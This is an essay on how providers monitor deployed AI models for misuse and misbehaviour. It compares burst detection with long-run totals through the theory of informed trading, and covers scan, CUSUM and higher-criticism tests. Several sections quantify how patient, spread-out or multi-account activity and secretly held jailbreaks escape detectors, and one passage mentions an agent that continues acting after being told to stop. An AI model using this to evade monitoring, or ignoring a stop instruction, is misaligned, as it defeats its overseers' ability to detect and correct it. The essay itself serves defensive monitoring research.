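# Bursts of unusual activity versus aggregate statistics in monitoring deployed AI systems

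## What does a monitor of a deployed AI system see, and why compare it with a stock market?

Companies that run large AI models for other people, including Anthropic and OpenAI, monitor the models' traffic for misuse and misbehaviour. Misuse is when a person or organisation turns the system to a harmful or forbidden purpose. Misbehaviour is when the system itself takes a harmful or unauthorised action that no user asked for. A monitor can search for bursts, which are short periods when activity departs sharply from its usual level and then returns. It can also compute aggregate statistics (totals, averages or rates over a long period or a large population) and watch for them to shift. Financial economists have worked for forty years on the related problem of how to tell, from little more than a stream of buy and sell orders, that some traders know something the rest of the market does not.

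Suppose one account sends 5,000 requests in a single hour and then stops, while another sends 60 a day for three months, about 5,400 in all. Their quarterly totals are almost the same, but the fast account sends more than one request a second during its burst and the slow one averages two or three an hour. Neither pattern proves misuse. The fast account may belong to a firm sorting a backlog of invoices, and the slow one to a student or to somebody assembling the parts of a cyberattack. A provider that searches only for bursts will never examine the slow account, and one that reads only quarterly totals cannot tell the two apart and may learn of the fast one months late.

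### What the provider can observe

The richest evidence is the content of the conversation, meaning what the user wrote and what the model answered. OpenAI by default logs the use of its programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software calls its models. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and they may include prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers. A provider can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces each word. Agents, which are models with tools for running code, calling other software or sending messages, also produce a record of tool calls, which shows what the system tried to do.

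Without reading any text, the provider can also see when each request arrived, how many came before it and which network address it came from. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also covers names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information. This data can settle a case that the text leaves unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure clues. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

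How long a provider may keep this data is as much a commercial dispute as a technical one. Many business customers want zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and responses once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, and it later made exceptions for some organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI announced a different approach that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look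 for patterns across related interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys, and that OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

Anthropic has since taken the same approach. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google operates them on its cloud. Under such arrangements, software can read every prompt and response, but the provider's investigators read none of them, and the customer has to decide what an alert means.

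A 30-day store holds at most 1,800 of the slow account's 5,400 requests at any moment, so a three-month total exists only if somebody keeps a running count after the text is deleted.

### From one exchange to the whole population

The provider must also choose a unit of monitoring, which is what it scores. Providers usually start with one exchange, a prompt and its answer, but they can also score smaller units. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word), so it can raise an alarm before the answer is finished.

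A session is all the exchanges in one conversation or one agent's task. Providers cannot always tell which exchanges belong to the same session. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions, although it can follow work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own programming tool.

Scoring a whole account lets a monitor consider separate sessions together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation alone could come from a system administrator. *Magnet* (2026) says current misuse detection fails mainly in this gap between sessions, and recommends that defenders track what a user has progressively enabled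 the system to produce instead of inferring intent from each conversation.

Attackers can open more accounts, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses requests in groups. It gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, then places it in a cluster with similar requests from other users. When a request scores high by itself, or when several moderate scores accumulate in one cluster, a language model examines the related requests together. About 99% of traffic has negligible delay. Anthropic's distillation case is an example of what such grouping can reveal. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

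The largest unit is the population of all users. For its study of agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and found that nearly half were for software engineering. A sample like that can show a change in how people use a model, but it can't identify which users are misusing it.

None of these units corresponds exactly to a person. A company may serve thousands of its own customers through one API account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that such companies attach to each request a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. Without these identifiers, the provider may see a burst that is only the combined ordinary use of many people.

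### Baselines and errors

Activity is unusual only relative to a baseline, the record of past activity against which the provider judges new activity. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* warns that a baseline may fail to capture the legitimate diversity of use. A baseline may also go out of date. In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the model starts work to when it stops. Anthropic found that the median turn stayed near 45 seconds for months, while over roughly the same period the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone watching only the median would have missed this growth. A rule fixed in September 2025 to flag turns longer than 25 minutes would have produced more and more alarms by January, with no increase in misbehaviour.

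A detector's power, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the probability that it flags a case it is meant to catch. Its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both, so power means little without the false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues report that their classifier caught 93.1% of harmful test segments, against 72.7% for a monitor that read the text, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign records.

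Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misuse. Suppose 100 accounts in a million are misusing a model, and a detector has a power of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per account. It flags 93 guilty accounts and 49,995 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 540 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,000.

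A monitor's power to detect attacks also depends on the unit it examines. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one context, at a false-alarm rate of 5% per session. When the attacker spread the same kind of task over several accounts, the monitor caught about a fifth of the attacks.

### The dealer's problem

The stock market poses a simpler version of this problem. A market maker, or dealer, offers to trade with anyone, buying at one price, the bid, and selling at a slightly higher price, the ask. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. The sequence of buy and sell orders that reaches the market is the order flow, and the difference between buying and selling over a period, usually as a share of all trading, is the order imbalance. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) explains that dealers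 earn the spread but lose money on the stock they accumulate and through adverse selection, their tendency to trade with better-informed people just when their own prices are wrong.

A dealer trades a share that is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 tomorrow. The dealer values it at $100, bids $99 and asks $101. Most customers trade for reasons unrelated to tomorrow's news, such as paying a bill or investing savings, and the dealer earns $1 on average from each of them. But when a customer who knows the share will be worth $110 buys at $101, the dealer loses $9. If one customer in ten is informed, the nine gains of $1 exactly cover the loss, so $2 is the narrowest spread the dealer can afford. If two in ten are informed, the spread must be $4, and uninformed customers pay more to cover the dealer's losses to informed ones.

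The example is a simplified version of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) explains the general logic. As the number of informed traders grows, any given order is more likely to be based on information, so the dealer widens the spread. In the paper's preferred model, the effect is reversed because the informed traders are AI systems whose orders resemble one another, and the dealer can partly filter out what the orders have in common. The distillation accounts were also detected because they resembled one another.

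The dealer can't tell whether a single order is informed, but can learn from a sequence of orders because purchases are slightly more likely when the news is good. After one purchase, the dealer in the example raises the estimate to $101 and offers to buy at $100 and sell at about $102. A third purchase in a row would cost about $103. Economists call the price change per unit of net buying the price impact, and its standard measure is Kyle's lambda, named after Albert Kyle. In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern lists lambda, the spread and the order imbalance among the usual proxies for informed trading.

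### The analogy and its defects

A stock dealer and an AI provider both serve many people, most of whom have innocent reasons for coming. A few have something to hide and would be treated differently if it were known, so they benefit from looking like the rest. The two settings correspond as follows.

| Stock market | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge of an asset's value | Hidden purpose |
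| Uninformed trading | Ordinary use |
| Dealer | Provider |
| Order flow | Stream of requests and tool calls |
| Time until the news becomes public | Time until the opportunity closes |
| Price | No counterpart |

No published work appears to apply the theory of informed trading to monitoring AI systems. The comparison is a hypothesis to be tested, and some of its flaws are already clear.

A dealer learns the direction, size and time of an order, whereas an AI provider can read the request itself or have software read it. When the text reveals the purpose, the theory of order flow adds little. The theory could matter for requests that look harmless. Brown and colleagues cite a real operation against thirty targets in which the attackers gave Claude Code small tasks such as mapping a system or validating credentials.

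The provider usually also sees an account, while a textbook dealer faces anonymous orders. This difference is smaller than it looks, because fraudulent accounts don't show the provider who is really using them, and many real dealers know their clients. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, describe markets in which clients ask a dealer for a quote and the dealer sorts them into tiers.

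Stock orders also have a sign, because each is either a purchase or a sale. Ordinary purchases and sales tend to cancel, so a large imbalance stands out against a natural baseline near zero. Requests to an AI model have no opposite to cancel them, so the provider has to estimate what normal volume would have been, and any error in that estimate also affects the measure of excess volume that triggers an alarm.

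The most serious gap in the comparison may be that AI traffic produces no public number like a market price. A price sums up what everyone has inferred so far, and it makes up for some of the dealer's losses to informed traders. In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability*, informed orders hurt dealers most when the market as a whole was poorly informed, and dealers' profits tended to rise as it became better informed. A dealer also recovers losses by charging all traders a little more through the spread, but an AI provider can't make good the harm of a cyberattack by charging all its users a little more. It has to find the particular account responsible, so its work resembles a market regulator's as much as a dealer's.

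Misbehaviour is the weakest part of the comparison with a stock market. Informed traders plan when to act, and Ahern found that sophisticated insiders time their trades for days when they are harder to notice. A misbehaving model need not have a plan. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Such an agent may have no secret to protect and no deadline, and the cause of any burst in its activity may simply be a loop that repeats a failed step a thousand times.

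## Why would someone with secret knowledge act in a burst, and why might they wait?

Someone with a valuable secret has to decide how much to act on it and how fast, and both decisions affect what a monitor can see. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard account. In the model, one insider knows what a share will be worth when trading ends. Uninformed customers, whom Kyle calls noise traders, buy and sell at random. Dealers see only the sum of all orders and never learn who placed each one. Competition among dealers forces the price to equal their best estimate of the share's value, given that sum.

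### The size of a hidden order

In the simplest version everyone trades once. Call the final value v and the price before trading p₀. Before trading, the dealers expect v to fall around p₀ in a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵥ, which measures how much the insider is likely to know that they don't. The noise traders' net order, u, is also normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. The insider knows v but not u, and chooses an order x. Kyle proved that the model has exactly one equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules:

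x = β(v − p₀), where β = σᵤ/σᵥ

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

Here β is the number of shares the insider buys per dollar of mispricing, and λ is Kyle's lambda, the price impact of each share.

The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. A larger order earns the margin on more shares but shrinks that margin, because it raises the price of every share in the order. Expected profit peaks at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which moves the price halfway from p₀ to v. The dealers have to work out how much an extra share in the total order should change their estimate of v, which depends on β. The two formulas above are the only pair that satisfies both the insider's and the dealers' conditions.

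Suppose σᵥ is $2, σᵤ is 10,000 shares, and the insider knows the share is worth $3 more than its price. Then β is 5,000 shares per dollar, so the insider buys 15,000 shares. Since λ is one cent per 100 shares, the order raises the price by $1.50 on average and earns an expected $22,500. An order of 10,000 or 20,000 shares would earn an expected $20,000, and an order of 30,000 would earn nothing on average.

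Noise trading, which Kyle calls camouflage, would by itself produce a net order of 15,000 shares or more, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so the dealers cannot conclude much from seeing one. An insider with news of typical size, one σᵥ, places an order of exactly σᵤ, the typical size of the noise.

If the standard deviation of ordinary trading, σᵤ, doubles to 20,000 shares, the insider's order doubles to 30,000. Lambda halves, so the price still moves by $1.50, and the expected profit doubles to $45,000. The order is still one and a half times σᵤ, so a monitor that scaled its threshold with the noise would catch the insider exactly as often as before. Growth in an AI provider's traffic could likewise hide larger misuse, but if customers act independently, doubling their number raises σᵤ by only about 41%.

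### Why a lone insider trades gradually

With many rounds of trading, a large purchase keeps the price higher in later rounds because the dealers remember it. The insider does better to split the order, paying lower prices for the early shares instead of the final, raised price for all 15,000 at once. Kyle shows that continuous trading doubles the insider's profit compared with a single round, averaged over all the news an insider might have. In the example's market, it rises from $10,000 to $20,000.

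The insider also has reason to save the secret if the market will absorb orders more easily later, and to trade hard now if it will absorb them less easily. In Kyle's continuous equilibrium, lambda stays constant, so the insider has neither reason. The secret enters the price at a steady rate and is fully reflected in it when trading ends.

Over any short interval, the noise swamps the insider's trades, which differ from it only in that they tend to go in the same direction from one period to the next. Even so, adding up orders over a longer time doesn't expose the insider in this model, because Kyle's formulas imply that the total order flow has the same distribution with the insider as with noise traders alone. The insider buys less whenever noise traders have already pushed the price up, and so partly cancels their orders. On the day of the $3 secret, the net total is 15,000 shares, which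 noise traders alone would equal or exceed on about 13% of days.

A search for bursts would miss this insider, and so would an aggregate statistic for the whole market. Someone who could separate the orders by customer, as an AI provider often can, might notice that one customer kept buying.

### What makes an insider hurry

Insiders have less reason to wait when they compete. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modeled several insiders who know the same secret and do not cooperate. Competition lowers their combined profit even in the one-round example. If lambda stays the same, two insiders buy 10,000 shares each, move the price by $2 and make $20,000 between them, which is less than a single insider would have earned. With many rounds, waiting no longer helps, because each insider's trades reveal the secret that the others were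 saving, so they all trade aggressively at the start. As the rounds get closer together, the price reflects the secret almost immediately. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, point out that this takes only two informed traders.

The race depends on the rivals knowing nearly the same thing, so a group of informed people may not produce a burst if their information differs. Boco, Germain and Rousseau find a "rat race" throughout trading when the insiders' signals contain little error. With noisier signals, the insiders wait at first, and a weaker race starts only in the last rounds. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, find that when signals differ, the price late in trading reflects less information than it would have with a single insider.

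An insider without rivals may also trade quickly to avoid risk. Kyle's insider cares only about average profit. In the 1994 paper by Holden and Subrahmanyam, the lone insider also dislikes risk and trades much faster, because the prices of later trades are uncertain.

Another factor is urgency, meaning how little time remains before the secret loses its value. Ahern measures it as one divided by the number of days until the announcement. Kyle's continuous trader has an even expected pace throughout, so a known deadline doesn't by itself cause a rush at the end. An unpredictable deadline changes the pattern. *Insider Trading, Stochastic Liquidity, and Equilibrium Prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) extends Kyle's model to cases where the secret may come out at any moment. If the chance of this is constant, at ρ per day, and the insider expects no trend in ordinary trading, the dealers'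 uncertainty (measured as a variance) falls in proportion to e^(−2ρt) after t days.

The secret is expected to last 1/ρ, and the insider gives away half of the advantage in about 35% of that time. This takes about three and a half days for a secret expected to last ten days, and about eight hours for one expected to last a day. In both cases the insider trades fastest at the beginning. Whether a monitor sees a burst depends on how the secret's expected life compares with the period over which the monitor counts. In daily totals, trading on the one-day secret appears as a spike, while trading on the ten-day secret appears as higher activity over about a week.

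### What makes an insider wait

Kyle assumed that the amount of noise trading never changes, but real markets have quiet and busy periods. In Collin-Dufresne and Fos's model, when noise trading is as likely to rise as to fall, the insider scales orders to its current amount. When it tends to return to a normal level, the insider trades less in quiet periods in order to trade more in busy ones, when a large order will move the price less.

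The insider trades most when everyone else does, and price impact is low on those days, so a monitor who takes a high lambda as the sign of informed trading would be looking on the wrong days. Activist investors, who buy shares to influence a company's management, seem to behave this way. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, found that activists bought when a stock was easy to trade, and bought faster once a ten-day disclosure window had begun.

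If people who misuse AI systems do the same, their requests will arrive during working hours or in the rush that follows a product launch. Their share of all traffic may then barely change. Each of their accounts would still show a burst against its own baseline, but so would thousands of innocent accounts on the same day.

### What prosecuted insiders did

Court records give some idea of how real insiders time their trades. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Becker Meets Kyle*, collected 5,058 trades made from 1995 to 2015 in 840 firms, drawn from 453 cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The complaints often record when a person received a tip, when they traded and when the news became public.

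The median time between the tip and the public announcement was 13 days (mean 28). The median insider waited two days before the first trade (mean 8), and the median time between the first and last trades was eight days (mean 19). The means were much longer because some mergers took months to be announced.

About one insider in five traded on a single day. Among the others, the median insider spread the trades over 71% of the time available, with the money divided equally between the first and second halves of the trading period. This is broadly what Kyle's theory predicts for a lone insider. However, the measure of spreading uses only the dates of the first and last trades, so two purchases a week apart score as high as a purchase every day of that week. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) describes a larger sample of more than 6,500 trades and 530 investigations,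 in which the median insider placed two trades over two weeks. Most of these insiders look more like people placing a few separate orders than like Kyle's continuous trader.

The individual orders were not always small, either. On days when insiders traded, they accounted on average for about 11% of the volume in the stock and 34% of the volume in its options. An insider who took their time could therefore still stand out on the days they traded. Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, trade less than shares, so insider trades in them are harder to hide.

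Some of the one-day traders may have had good reason to trade in a single day. They tended to trade smaller quantities, and someone with a small order gains little by splitting it. Some may also have feared that the news would come out early. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested whether this fear affected trading by comparing merger news, which can break on any day, with other news such as earnings, which usually has a scheduled date. Insiders with merger tips waited for a smaller share of the available time before starting, by about a third of a standard deviation, and spread their trades less, by 18% of a standard deviation. Both differences are in the direction that the theory of unpredictable deadlines predicts, though neither is large.

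Every person in these samples was caught. Regulators find some cases through unusual trading and others through tips or earlier investigations. If unusual trading makes a case easier to find, one-day traders are probably overrepresented among prosecuted insiders, and the most patient insiders may not appear in the records at all.

### The fear of being caught

Kyle's insider worries about the price and has no fear of the police. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta add an expected penalty to the model. The regulator catches the insider with probability q and imposes a fine equal to a constant c times the square of the number of shares traded. In a single round, the best order becomes

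x = (v − p₀)/(2(λ + qc))

so the expected penalty enters the formula exactly as an addition to price impact. In the earlier example, suppose that qc equals lambda. The expected fine on 15,000 shares would then be $22,500, the same as the expected profit. If the dealers' lambda did not change, the insider would cut the order by half, to 7,500 shares.

With two rounds, the penalty also changes when the insider trades. An insider with no fear of prosecution trades more heavily as the deadline approaches, while one who fears it makes smaller, more even trades, which moves some of them earlier. In the 2019 version of the model, the chance of being caught does not depend on how unusual the trading looks. In the published version, the regulator screens for abnormal order flow, which gives the insider a direct reason to avoid bursts.

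Two changes in American enforcement provided a test. In 2014 a federal appeals court made it harder to prosecute people who had received a tip second-hand, and those people then increased their trading by 30.8% of a standard deviation. Insiders in the Manhattan prosecutor's district traded less aggressively while Preet Bharara, who had a reputation for pursuing such cases, held the office. They also acted on more valuable tips, which suggests that they stopped trading on minor ones. The evidence on timing is weaker. Timing shifted in the predicted direction in both tests, but the change was statistically significant only after the court ruling.

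This part of the theory may apply to AI systems better than the original model does. With no market price to move, lambda is in effect zero and Kyle's reason for patience disappears. The only remaining reason is qc, the fear of losing access or being prosecuted. Someone who thinks nobody is watching has no reason to go slowly and will send requests as fast as the provider's rate limits allow, while someone who knows the provider looks for bursts has a good reason to avoid them. A burst detector could therefore perform well in its first months and worse once people learned about it, even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

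### Which kinds of misuse have a deadline?

The theory predicts that bursts should reveal people who are hurried, in competition or careless, and miss people who are patient. Researchers could test this. There is already some support from stock markets, where Ahern found that the usual measures detected insiders only when their information was short-lived. For AI traffic, the prediction depends on which users are in a hurry.

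A thief with a stolen API key probably has reason to hurry. The owner may revoke the key at any moment, which matches the unpredictable deadline in Collin-Dufresne and Fos. If the key leaked in public, other thieves may also have it and use up whatever access is left. But heavy use runs up a bill that the owner may notice, so a thief can make the key last longer by using it sparingly. The market models, by contrast, assume the insider cannot affect the deadline. A thief who wants a little access for a long time might never produce a burst.

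The release of a new model creates a different kind of deadline, because people look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the model's safeguards, and the provider tries to block the ones it discovers. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone who wants to use it is in the position of Holden and Subrahmanyam's rivals. Each use makes the provider more likely to notice and block it, and nobody gains by holding back. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret is closer to Kyle's lone insider, and may get the most from it by using it rarely and mixing it with ordinary requests. The same prompt could therefore produce a burst of activity if it is published and almost no visible activity if it is kept secret.

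An attacker who wants to exploit a software flaw before its maker fixes it is also short of time, and so is someone who wants to influence an election next week. Other misuse has no obvious deadline. A group that writes messages for romance scams can keep a steady pace for years. So can someone slowly collecting the knowledge needed to make a weapon, who may have good reason to keep to ordinary hours and volumes.

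The pace may also differ between an account and the campaign it belongs to. An operator who expects the provider to close each fraudulent account within days has reason to use each one heavily while it lasts and then open another. Each account then shows a burst, even though the campaign runs at a constant rate for months. An operator with enough accounts can also spread an urgent job so thinly that no single account departs from its baseline. A provider therefore can't tell from an operator's urgency alone whether a burst will appear in individual accounts or in the campaign's total activity.

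Innocent users have deadlines as well. Students write essays the night before they are due, and companies process their accounts at the end of the quarter. The noise traders in Kyle's model are never in a hurry, so a provider cannot use the model to predict how many of the bursts it sees will be innocent.

A fair test would start with misuse that a provider had discovered other than through its volume, such as from a police tip or a classifier that reads the text. Researchers could sort those cases by whether the person had a deadline or rivals, then compare the timing of the requests. If bursts are just as common among people with neither a deadline nor rivals, the theory of informed trading is of little use for monitoring AI systems.

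## When does a burst carry more evidence than a total?

Suppose a monitor records an account's activity for T days, and misuse raises that activity on L consecutive days. The monitor can add up the whole record or look for the part that stands out most. The better choice depends mainly on how concentrated the misuse is and how many places the monitor has to look.

### Two tests of one account

Standardising activity makes the comparison easier. The monitor subtracts the account's usual daily average from each day's activity and divides by the account's usual standard deviation. If an account averages 60 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20, a day with 100 requests scores 2. We assume for now that scores on ordinary days are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Misuse adds d to the score on each of the L days.

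The sum of T ordinary scores has a variance of T, so the monitor divides it by √T to return it to the standard scale. For a window of L days it divides by √L. On average, misuse then raises the two statistics by these amounts:

total: dL/√T

window covering exactly the L days: d√L

Relative to noise, a burst causes a larger increase in the count for its L-day window than in the total for all T days. The increase is larger by a factor of √(T/L), because the window leaves out the days that contribute only noise. For one day in a 90-day quarter, the factor is about 9.5.

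A window also needs a higher alarm threshold than a total. Nobody knows in advance which days to examine, so the monitor tries many windows, and each gives an innocent account another chance to set off an alarm. Only 1% of innocent accounts have a total above 2.33, but if the monitor applied that threshold to each day separately, about 60% would exceed it at least once in 90 days. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% for the whole quarter, the monitor has to raise the daily threshold to 3.69.

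A one-day burst of d = 5, which is 100 extra requests for the account in the example, raises the total by only 0.53 standard deviations. A test on the total detects this burst about 4% of the time, while the busiest-day test detects it about 90% of the time. An increase of d = 0.5 on all 90 days, or ten extra requests a day, raises the total by 4.74 standard deviations. The test on the total detects this increase about 99% of the time, but the busiest-day test detects it only about 6% of the time because no single day stands out.

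### Spreading out the same amount of misuse

The steady account made 900 extra requests and the bursty one only 100, so a fair comparison must hold the amount of misuse, M = dL, constant. The increase is then M/√T for the total and M/√L for the window. Spreading the work over more days weakens the window's evidence but leaves the total's unchanged, because M/√T does not depend on L. The results for 900 extra requests (M = 45) follow.

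| Days of misuse | Extra requests a day | Power of the total | Power of the busiest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 99% | over 99% |
| 9 | 100 | 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 45 | 99% | 79% |
| 30 | 30 | 99% | 35% |
| 90 | 10 | 99% | 6% |

A small job is much easier to hide. With 100 extra requests, the test on the total has 4% power however the user spreads them across days. The busiest-day test has 90% power if they all come on one day, but only 23% if the user splits them equally between two days.

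Longer windows recover some of this loss. If the duration of the misuse were known, the monitor could use windows of exactly that length. For misuse lasting less than about 50 days, these windows would reach 90% power with less misuse than the total requires, even with a cautious threshold that ignores the overlap between windows.

Monitoring the total does limit what a patient user can do. A test on the total reaches 90% power at about 680 extra requests in a quarter and about 1,380 in a year, so a period four times as long allows only about twice as much misuse for the same chance of detection. Any constant rate of misuse becomes detectable if the record is long enough. An increase of half a standard deviation takes 52 days to detect with 90% power, while an increase of a tenth takes more than three and a half years. A provider that keeps only 30 days of records has 66% power to detect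 the half-deviation increase, compared with 99% over a quarter. Keeping only 30 days of records barely reduces its power to detect one-day bursts.

### Searching windows of every length

In practice, the monitor doesn't know when misuse began or how long it lasted, so it can examine many windows of time and take the highest standardised score among them, which is called a scan statistic. According to *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021), statisticians originally defined it for windows of one fixed width, and an early use was to find periods with unusually many events. If windows can be any width in whole days, a 90-day record contains 4,095 of them.

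The flaw in this wider search is that the short windows determine the threshold, which the long windows must also exceed. A quarter contains 90 separate one-day windows but only three separate 30-day windows, and the highest of 90 random scores is usually larger than the highest of three. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) analyses this flaw for the same model of a raised average in normal noise.

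Chan and Walther simulated records of 10,000 observations, with signals that raised the total in the matching window by four standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ordinary scan detected about 40% of the signals regardless of their length. A scan that subtracts a penalty from each window's score detected 37% when the signal covered a hundredth of the record and 89% when it covered half. The penalty is √(2 ln(eT/L)), where T is the length of the record and L is the length of the window. In a 90-day record, it is 3.3 for a one-day window and 1.4 for a window covering all 90 days.

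Such a scan checks for both bursts and a high total, because the total is the longest window. However, it works best when the unusual days are next to each other. According to *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011), adjacency lowers the smallest detectable increase by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of raised observations. Someone who misused an account on nine scattered days could therefore increase its daily activity by about three times as much without being detected as someone who misused it on nine consecutive days.

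### Raising the alarm while misuse continues

A provider would rather stop misuse than find it at the end of the quarter. The standard method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced. It keeps a running score W that starts at zero and changes with each new observation:

W₀ = 0, and Wₙ₊₁ = max(Wₙ + Yₙ₊₁, 0)

Y is the logarithm of the ratio of the day's activity's probability under misuse to its probability under ordinary use. For a standardised score x with a normal distribution, Y = dx − d²/2. Suppose the monitor sets d to 1. A day that scores 2.2 raises W from 0 to 1.7, a day that scores 1.8 raises it to 3.0, and an average day then lowers it to 2.5. The monitor sounds the alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Because W can't fall below zero, an account can't build up credit during quiet weeks, whereas in a total it could.

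Lorden and Moustakides proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter expected delay in the worst case. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process*, summarise this history. The delay is approximately

ln(1/α)/D

where α is the false-alarm rate per observation and D is the average amount of evidence that each observation of misuse contributes. Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and in the normal model it equals d²/2. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a budget: the detector has to collect ln(1/α) units of evidence and gains D units at each step. The paper applies it to a language model's output one token at a time. With D at about 3.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the shortest possible average delay is 1.3 tokens.

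Because α is a rate per observation, 1% per day would be far too loose. A false-alarm rate of 1% per quarter corresponds to about one in 9,000 per day, and the natural logarithm of 9,000 is 9.1. When d = 5, each day contributes 12.5 units, so the alarm should usually come on the first day. When d = 0.5, the daily contribution falls to 0.125 units and the delay is about 9.1 / 0.125, or 73 days.

Baron and Malov prove that a threshold of ln((n + 1)/α) keeps the chance of any false alarm in n observations below α, whatever the two distributions are. Here α applies to the whole period, so the threshold for 90 days at 1% is again 9.1. A tighter version that uses the distributions lowers the threshold to 7.5 for the half-deviation increase. This shortens the delay to about 60 days, so the alarm comes a month before the quarterly total is complete.

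A CUSUM requires choosing d in advance. One designed for an increase of 0.5 gains only about 2.4 on a day that scores 5, so it would miss the one-day burst. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his method, which instead estimates the size of the change from the data. When false alarms are very rare, its detection delay is approximately the same as that of a CUSUM designed for the true size.

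### When the burst ends before the alarm

The usual theory of CUSUM assumes that a change is permanent once it starts. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) study changes that end by themselves in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*. A late alarm is still useful in some applications, such as detecting water contamination, but may be worthless in others, such as detecting an attack that has already succeeded. They therefore measure the probability of detecting a change before it ends, and limit the probability of a false alarm within any short period.

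One study compared CUSUM with two methods that use only recent observations: a version of CUSUM with a limited memory, and a moving sum over a fixed window. The activity rose by one standard deviation for five to ten observations. The methods caught between 37% and 42% of these changes when the chance of a false alarm in any ten observations was 1%, which would compound to about 9% over 90. A moving sum with adjusted early thresholds did best. When the false-alarm probability was cut to 0.01%, the limited-memory CUSUM did best, but it caught only 6%. Even good methods will miss most brief, moderate bursts if the provider can tolerate few false alarms.

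A provider that only needs to know afterwards whether a burst occurred can use the highest value W reached during the period, which Baron and Malov show is the likelihood-ratio test statistic for a temporary change. The threshold of 9.1 also works for this test.

### A few unusual accounts among a million

A whole population can contain good evidence of misuse even when no single account does. John Tukey illustrated the idea with a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a test of the whole collection, which he called higher criticism:

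HC = √N (F − α)/√(α(1 − α))

N is the number of tests and F is the fraction of them that are significant at level α. The young scientist's result is −0.43, below the threshold of 2 that Tukey suggested as evidence of something real. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) calculate HC at many levels of α and take the highest value. Taking the highest value requires a stricter threshold, about 4 for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

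In simulations of a million cases, where one in a thousand had its score raised by two standard deviations, higher criticism clearly separated these populations from purely random ones. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the cases are accounts. If all were innocent, about 483 would score above 3.3 by chance. With 1,000 misusers among them, the expected number is 579, which is 4.4 standard deviations higher. The average score of all accounts rises by only two of its own standard deviations, so a test of the average would detect the misuse 37% of the time, and a test of the highest individual score would detect it about 15% of the time. A population total and a search for the most extreme account are both poor tests here because the evidence is a slight excess of moderately high scores.

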